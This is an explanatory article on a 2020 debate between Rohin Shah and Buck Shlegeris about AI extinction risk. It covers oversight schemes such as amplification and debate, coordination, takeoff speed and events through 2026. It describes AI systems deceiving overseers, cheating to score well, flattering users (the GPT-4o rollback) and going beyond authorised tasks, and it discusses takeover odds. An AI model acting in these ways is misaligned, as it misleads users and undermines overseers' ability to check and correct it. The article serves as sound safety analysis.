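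A more direct approach is to look for situations in which a system misbehaves and train it not to. The *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* describes a version that aims at corrigibility. Roughly, a corrigible system does not deceive people, asks them when it is unsure and lets them shut it down. A second system searches for situations in which the first would stop being corrigible, using tools that show what the first is computing. Critics expect machine learning systems to learn a subtly wrong idea of corrigibility. Shah answers that the search is meant to find the cases where that idea fails. But to find them all, the searching system should be more capable than the one it examines, so people need some way to supervise the searching system.

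### Three ways to supervise work beyond human ability

A system that copies people's demonstrations cannot easily do better than they do. A system trained on people's ratings of its results can surpass them, but only in ways they can recognise. The podcast covered three proposals for getting past this limit.

Iterated amplification repeatedly uses copies of a model to answer parts of a harder question. Suppose that answering one big question properly means splitting it into ten subquestions, splitting each of those into ten, and so on for five levels. That gives 100,000 small tasks. At ten minutes each they take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work, before anyone has combined the answers. The method tries to get the result without doing all that work:

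1. Developers train a model to answer ten-minute questions as a person would.
2. A person takes a harder question and splits it into ten. Copies of the model answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. This is amplification.
3. Developers train a new model to give the combined answer directly, which is much faster. This is distillation.
4. They go back to the second step with the new model.

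After the first round, the model gives in one step an answer that would have taken ten small tasks. After five rounds, its answer replaces all 100,000 small tasks, though no person has handled more than one split at a time.

This works only if each round preserves enough of the quality and good intentions of the one before. Repetition can use up a safety margin, as it does in a simpler method called quantilisation, where a system picks at random from the best fifth of the actions that a trusted policy might take. If the trusted policy has at most a 1% chance of disaster, the new one has at most a 5% chance. Repeating the step raises the limit to 25%, and a third round raises it to 125%, so it no longer limits the risk. In iterated amplification, many well-meaning parts may not add up to a well-meaning whole, or a clever argument could lead one of the people astray. One suggestion is to give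 each person only very small questions, which leave little room for such arguments.

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. Developers train the systems by self-play and reward each for winning. They hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy. Debate also saves work because at each level the debaters go to the subquestion they disagree about most. In the example above, the judge follows one path down five levels and never looks at most of the 100,000 tasks.

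By early 2020 researchers had tried debate on simple image sets, such as handwritten digits, and on question answering. In a simplified theoretical model, debates that run long enough reach the truth, but some questions are too complex to settle in a debate of limited length, and these results do not carry over well to real debates. Shlegeris said that when he gave talks on debate to computer scientists, they doubted that truth would win. A debater trained by self-play could also learn to win without learning to withstand every dishonest trick, just as self-play in the robot games produced players that beat normal opponents but lost to a flailing one.

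Recursive reward modelling works from the bottom up. Developers train AI systems to help people evaluate easy tasks, then use those systems to help train evaluators for harder tasks, and so on. To evaluate a city plan, for example, people might use one assistant to predict the traffic and another to check the costs. Developers could then train a city-designing system on ratings that people could not have made alone. Shlegeris preferred iterated amplification because he thought recursive reward modelling would require people to work out for themselves how to divide up the evaluation. Shah pointed out that developers could train a system to do the dividing, and Shlegeris called that a really good point.

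All three methods try to approximate what people would conclude if they had a very long time to think. Shlegeris thought the ideas were better than he had expected anyone to find, though he was not very optimistic that any of them would work. He liked that developers can choose who gives the feedback. For instance, they could train candidates for a month and keep the best half.

### Can small tasks add up to any task?

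The proposals depend on the factored cognition hypothesis, the claim that any task we care about can be split into small tasks that people could do quickly. It is far from obvious that someone could run a company this way. Shah said he first thought it would never work.

He became more hopeful for two reasons. First, a large part of the tree can be spent on how to approach the problem. Someone who has to run a company can start by asking what a chief executive should think about, rather than dividing the work into obvious parts such as hiring and finance. Second, the tree can be equivalent to thousands of years of human work, because the trained model only approximates it and nobody has to carry it out.

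The argument against this is that some thinking seems to require one person to hold a lot of context or have a flash of insight. Shah's example was the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who could hear a hard problem, sense that the answer must be a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) and then ask himself which one. Shah suggested that a big enough tree could try many possibilities, discover which intuitions work and then rely on them without knowing why they work.

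Shlegeris objected that a tree cannot solve a problem by searching through every possible way of searching. Distillation can speed up a process that is large only because people do it inefficiently, but it cannot reduce the work when a problem requires an exponential amount. Shah agreed, and replied that if Ramanujan could solve a problem almost instantly, some efficient method must exist. It was an open question whether distillation would find that method.

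Shlegeris gave factored cognition a 30% to 50% chance of basically working. Shah said he might arrive at any number between 20% and 80% after a day's thought. The research organisation Ought was studying the hypothesis, and Shlegeris wished there were a second organisation like it. He thought people who love discussing how thinking works could form teams of four and make progress on their own.

### Knowing what the system knows

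Even a very good supervisor can lack information that the system has. Suppose an AI system has access to a million books and has to write an original novel. It combines plots and passages from five of them. The result looks original, and a supervisor who hasn't read those five books gives it a high score. To be sure of catching the copying, the supervisor would have to check all million books, even if the system had opened only ten. Supervising the system would then take far more work than running it.

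Universality means that a supervisor knows everything relevant that the system it supervises knows. If the system copied something to look original, such a supervisor would see both the copying and the reason for it, and could penalise it. The hope behind iterated amplification is that a large enough tree of people has this property with respect to any sufficiently smaller computation. Shah was more excited about universality than about factored cognition because it seemed to him to capture most of what people want from supervision. Shlegeris thought universality would solve about half of his problem with safety.

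Shah then raised the problem that universality covers only what a system knows now, and a system that is honest today might change later. It might one day discover that it can build a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that collects its energy, and realise that it wants to and that people would object. Only then would it begin to deceive them. A supervisor who knew everything the system knew would have had no warning, because the system itself had not known that it would deceive anyone.

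Shlegeris was not worried. If he could trust a system's answers, he would ask it for the best arguments that it was misaligned, and he thought any remaining failures would be pure accidents. Shah compared the system to teenagers in love, who sincerely swear undying oaths. Shlegeris answered that nobody had selected teenagers for the accuracy of their oaths, whereas developers could select AI systems for accurate predictions about themselves. Shah, for once the more pessimistic of the two, was unsure that people would coordinate to fix a subtle problem absent from existing systems, though he saw a good chance that there would be no problem. Shlegeris admitted that his own doubts about coordination probably applied here too.

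The discussion of universality drew on the work of Christiano, who later studied a closely related problem called eliciting latent knowledge. The problem is how to train a model to report what it knows when people cannot independently check the report.

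## Why Shah said 5% and Shlegeris said 50%

Researchers may never find a good way to supervise powerful AI systems, or they may find one that costs more than companies want to pay. Most of the gap between Shah's 5% and Shlegeris's 50% comes from what each expected people to do if safety turned out to be expensive.

### What the two numbers cover

Shah had partly carried his number over from an interview in August 2019. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he guessed that there was a 90% chance of AI not causing human extinction, even if longtermists did nothing more about it. (Longtermists give great weight to the distant future, and many people in AI safety were longtermists.) Over the years he has answered the question under several conditions:

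| Year | Condition | Shah's estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Longtermists do nothing more | 10% |
| 2019 | AI goes from below human level to far above it within about a week | 70%, perhaps more |
| 2020 | Longtermists keep working on the problem | 5% |
| 2021 | Nobody tries to solve the problem, and companies release systems that plainly caused harm in training | Perhaps 33% to 70% |

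Shah gave the last of these to the Future of Life Institute. He called his 5% and 10% "cached" answers and said he was too anchored on them to make fresh estimates. He also said he disliked such numbers because the methods for producing them are so arbitrary. Still, the 2021 range includes Shlegeris's 50%. Shah thought people would not ignore the problem, and he did not think AI would be safe if everyone did.

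Shah's figures are not fully consistent. On the podcast he first called the 5% unconditional, then added that it assumed a gradual takeoff, meaning AI progress without a sudden jump. For a sudden takeoff he accepted Perry's suggestion of 10%, far below the 70% he had given eight months earlier (though that figure excluded help from longtermists). If there is a one-in-five chance of a sudden takeoff, the total risk is 6% using the 10% figure and 18% using the 70% figure.

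The two men may also have been estimating slightly different events. Shah's 2019 figure covered only extinction caused by AI systems that pursue their own goals. It excluded, for example, a future in which people gradually hand the economy to AI and lose any say in it. On the podcast, Perry asked about existential risk from AI in general, and Shlegeris did not say exactly what his 50% included.

Neither problem explains a tenfold gap. Some arithmetic shows where most of it lies. Shlegeris gave a 30% chance that researchers would have good competitive alignment techniques by the time they mattered, meaning techniques so cheap that anyone who wants an aligned system can have one. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that these techniques remove the risk completely and that both men give them 30%. All the risk then falls in the other 70% of cases:

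- Shlegeris: 50% ÷ 0.7 ≈ 71%
- Shah: 5% ÷ 0.7 ≈ 7%

When safety is costly, then, Shlegeris expects a catastrophe about seven times in ten and Shah about one time in fourteen.

Shah thought 30% a bit high, and he gave perhaps 30% to there being no alignment problem, because the first thing people try might just work. Shlegeris thought there was almost surely a problem. If Shah gave competitive techniques a 25% chance in the cases where there is a problem, the remaining problem cases would make up about 53% of all cases. His 5% overall risk would then mean a risk of just under 10% in those remaining cases, still far below 71%.

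Shlegeris came to much the same conclusion during the conversation. He first named three disagreements, about how sudden takeoff would be, how hard alignment was and how well people would coordinate, but then decided that takeoff wasn't much of a crux for him and that the main dispute was about coordination and incentives.

Others shared Shah's optimism. In his summary of AI Impacts' interviews, Shah gives Christiano's estimate as a 10% loss in the expected value of the future, which concerted work by longtermists could reduce to 5%. A commenter on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* questioned whether 90% confidence was unusual for someone working full-time on AI safety.

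### Will anyone pay for safety?

Shlegeris's first example was Uber. He gives nearly every driver five stars, although he clearly prefers some to others, and Uber doesn't try very hard to find out which. He thought the service would be noticeably better for him if the drivers he preferred earned 30% more. Shah suspected that riders mostly care about price, and Shlegeris admitted that Uber might be right to ignore his idea. But he thought bad incentives survive because something else is always more urgent than fixing them.

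He expected the same with AI. Suppose a company sells city governments a language model that gives planning advice. The advice sounds good, but officials cannot easily tell whether it is actually good. They don't ask for a better-aligned product, so a firm that spends extra to make one loses customers to firms that don't. A cautious leading company cannot do much by itself either, because if it holds back its new system for a year, the companies behind it each move up a place.

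Shah replied that engineers often know about a misalignment and decide that fixing it isn't worth their time. He expected them to decide that it was worth their time as AI systems did more important work. He also expected warning shots, visible but survivable failures that make people take the problem more seriously. In his example, a restaurant trains an AI cashier to earn tips, and it starts giving away free meals. In the 2019 interview he had pointed to fairness, which researchers studied extensively once people noticed that AI systems were unfair. Companies did not stop deploying the systems, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The fairness example shows that researchers respond to a visible problem, but not that companies will delay deployment until it is solved.

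He also gave an argument for the other side. He said developers would probably choose a route to general AI, such as scaling up language models, before anyone knew which route was easiest to make safe. They would then have to align whatever they had chosen. Developers have since scaled up language models.

Shah thought regulation could make everyone take safety measures, as with cars and aircraft. Shlegeris answered that countries without such rules would gain a huge advantage in AI, and that cars are less safe in poor countries. With aircraft, he said, much of the effort goes into the design, and there are only two big manufacturers, so everyone gets the safer planes. If so, aircraft safety is close to a competitive technique, in the episode's terms, and the example helps Shah only if AI safety is as easy to copy. Shah still used the example in a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah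 on DeepMind*, where he gave "planes don't crash" as one of three observations that make him a little more optimistic. Shlegeris found Shah's Waymo example more convincing, calling it "slightly persuasive". Shah said Waymo had deployed self-driving cars more slowly than its rivals, mostly because of safety concerns.

Shah also doubted that companies would race regardless of the danger. Racing would give each company a little more control over the future but slightly increase the risk of extinction, which would be as bad for that company as for everyone else. Whether this is a bad trade depends on how much a company minds somebody else winning. For example, a hypothetical firm could raise its chance of leading from 10% to 15% by racing, while lowering humanity's chance of survival from 95% to 93%. The firm assigns a value of 1 to a world in which it leads.

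| Value to the firm of a world led by a rival | If it is cautious | If it races |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.9) = 0.86 | 0.93 × (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.9) = 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 0.52 | 0.93 × (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5) = 0.53 |

The first firm should hold back and the second should race, but a firm that does not believe in the risk should race in both cases. Shah himself noted this exception, saying he would worry more if powerful AI arrived while people still disagreed about whether the risk was real, or if a small lead could bring a decisive advantage.

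### Germs and bombs

Shlegeris asked for an example of the world handling a high-stakes problem well. Shah offered biosecurity, and Shlegeris said that if the world handled AI like that, "there's no way we're okay". Hardly anyone has a reason to kill everybody with a disease, so sloppy rules may be enough there, whereas a dangerous AI product could make its owner rich. Shah also thought the vast majority of biologists supported doing the right thing, but Shlegeris thought, based on his own conversations, that far fewer than half would agree that very dangerous research is bad. Both said they would be interested in a bet.

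In his written correction on biosecurity, Shah explained that he had been surprised that no catastrophic accident had happened, even though people had studied dangerous pathogens, altered some of them and run weapons programmes. The worst accident he knew of was an anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union, which killed about 100 people. (He dated it to 1971, but it happened in 1979.) He saw two possible problems with this evidence. The pathogens might never have been able to cause a catastrophe, since anthrax is very lethal but doesn't spread easily between people. He was also assuming that COVID-19 had a natural origin, and would change his mind significantly if it came from a failure of biosecurity.

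On nuclear weapons, Shlegeris cited Daniel Ellsberg, a former US nuclear planner, for the claim that the United States had secretly threatened several countries with first strikes. Shlegeris considered those threats already a failure of coordination. Shah gave more weight to the absence of a nuclear war. He said that if there had really been several close calls a year for decades, avoiding war would have taken unbelievable luck, so the usual account of the danger must be wrong somewhere. He may be right, but that is little evidence about whether companies would give up profits for safety.

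### Three decisions by AI companies

Events since 2025 are closer to what the two men were arguing about. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. The company explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of its testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but users in trials liked it, so OpenAI released it. This closely resembles Shah's cashier example, and the public reaction got the problem fixed. The episode also supports Shlegeris, because the trial users had preferred the worse product. People noticed the flattery because it was crude, and a subtler version might have stayed.

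In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitments to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company plans as its models become more capable. Critics were still citing the decision in November, The Next Web reported. Shah had told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that a company can always get out of a promise like that, and that Anthropic had already softened some of its wording. He thought the softening was good because ideas about safety change. Two or three years earlier, for example, people had wanted to add alignment research to training data, but now they preferred to filter it out so that models wouldn't learn to play a malicious AI or evade safeguards. He preferred outside evaluators with good access to the companies, and detailed public scorecards.

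This decision fits Shlegeris's view better than Shah's. In 2020, Shah hoped that companies would hold back together, or that a leader might do so alone. Instead, a leading company gave up its promise to stop even if others continued. Dropping the promise is weaker evidence than continuing with a model that the old policy would have stopped.

The best evidence for Shah came in September 2026, when Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. So one of the leading AI companies did hold back a product because of its behaviour. But the delay was much shorter than the year Shlegeris had imagined a company waiting, since OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra,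 in mid-November.

Shah had also said in 2019 that he would be very surprised if AI caused human extinction through deception without anyone first catching a less harmful deception. OpenAI's tests did catch some less harmful deceptions, but in the 2025 interview Shah acknowledged that safety methods must also work against systems that wait for the right moment to act, as an influence-seeking mesa-optimiser would.

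### How sudden would takeoff be?

Shah's optimism depends on a gradual takeoff because warning shots take time. He described a discontinuous takeoff as one in which AI improves by one unit a year, then two, then suddenly twenty or a hundred. If the yearly gains are one, two, three and five, takeoff is continuous, although progress may still become extremely fast.

Christiano proposed a test that uses the world economy. As AI Impacts quotes it, takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year doubling. Shlegeris cited the definition correctly, but the transcript then has him explain it as growth by a "factor four" over four years. The right factor is two. Output that doubles in n years grows at an annual rate g, where (1 + g)ⁿ = 2:

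| Time to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, so even the four-year doubling would be unlike anything in modern history. Christiano's slow takeoff could go from the start of the four-year doubling to the end of the one-year doubling in five years, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries. Shlegeris described slow takeoff as "things are insane before you have the human-level AI". He thought even AI no smarter than an octopus might transform the world.

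The test cannot detect every kind of takeoff. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, expected growth to stay at about 5% until AI suddenly killed everyone, in which case neither doubling would happen. Other critics argue that people could lose control of the outcome before growth speeds up.

Shah put the probability of a gradual takeoff at 95% if general AI arrived within a couple of decades, 80% if it took three to five decades, and 65% to 70% if it took centuries. He thought a sudden jump would probably need a new approach to AI, which would have more time to appear if general AI took longer. Shlegeris objected that the last figure was too low, and Shah allowed that it might also be 80%. Shah's figures reflected only his own model, and he predicted that five hours with someone from MIRI would make him think a sudden takeoff more likely. Shlegeris put the probability of a gradual takeoff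 at 70%, and said another hour of thought might change his estimate.

Both found Christiano's main argument persuasive. He argued that when many people are trying to do something, somebody does it fairly well before anybody does it very well. By the same reasoning, an AI that is fairly good at improving itself should come before one that is brilliant at it. For an exception, a new approach would have to overtake deep learning and then reach human level almost at once. Shlegeris still thought that possible. He said that relativity could have come 50 years earlier than it did, and that perhaps ten times as many very bright teenagers wanted to be AI researchers as had a decade before.

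Shah and Shlegeris differed more on how much a gradual takeoff would help. Shah valued the chance to test safety techniques on weaker systems. Shlegeris compared an AI as capable as a dog with one as capable as a person and one as capable as a thousand copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. He argued that some ways of controlling dogs don't work on people, and that some problems may not appear until the system is smarter than its testers. Shah answered that an AI as capable as a cashier would already have all the problems of motivation.

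Shah has since found more support for gradual progress. According to Wiblin, who hosted the 2025 interview, Shah worked with the research group Epoch AI to combine many benchmarks into one measure of capability, and progress since 2020 looked steady. But Shah also said that a model's tendency to misbehave could change a good deal from one version to the next, because it depends on details of the last stage of training. Test results for this year's model may therefore not apply to next year's, even if capabilities improve steadily.

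AI research may also speed up well before the economy does, in which case Christiano's test alone would not detect the change. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* predicts that AI will automate much of AI research first. If general AI arrives by 2100, it gives about a 30% chance that research goes from 20% automatable to fully automatable in under three years, and a 70% chance that this takes under ten. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share of work Claude led at one company doesn't show how much of the field's research AI could automate, but its rise while the world economy grew 3% fits the prediction.

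### Dates and later estimates

Shah thought general AI was as likely as not to arrive by 2050, and Shlegeris thought the same of a date around 2040. Shah seems not to have held his date firmly, since in August 2019 he had guessed there was a 50% chance within two decades, or by 2039. Many people in the field now expect general AI sooner. In February 2026, 59 people who had attended a meeting on existential risk answered a survey. Their median date for AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy was 2033. They also gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, though people who go to such meetings are more worried than most.

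Public figures' estimates are even further apart. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates ranging from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% to the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%. Hinton called such numbers "a wild guess".

In a 2026 online comment, Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. This doesn't mean he had lowered his estimate from 50%, because the older figure had no time limit. The new figure implies at least a 35% chance that AI capable of taking over will exist by about 2036. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that, after a takeover, half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance of literal extinction within 300 years. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives about a 9% risk of extinction from a takeover in the next decade, much lower than the 35% risk of losing control.

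Shah has since become less inclined to give numerical estimates. In the 2025 interview he called catastrophic misalignment plausible but said he doesn't expect it by default. He said developers might accidentally train a model to deceive, but they train it on tasks that last at most a week or a month. He argued that this would naturally produce a model that cheats to get a good score at the end of the task, not one with long-term ambitions that would make it want to take over the world. He gave little weight to the good behaviour of current models, because they are not yet capable enough to pose the problems that originally worried him.

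Shah expects AI to speed up its own development eventually, over years rather than months, and thinks safety research can speed up with it. He is less hopeful about governance, which takes different skills and whose practitioners may not want to hand their work to AI. He named governance as one of the two things he would work on if he had to change careers. In 2020 he counted on people to coordinate in time, and Shlegeris doubted they would.
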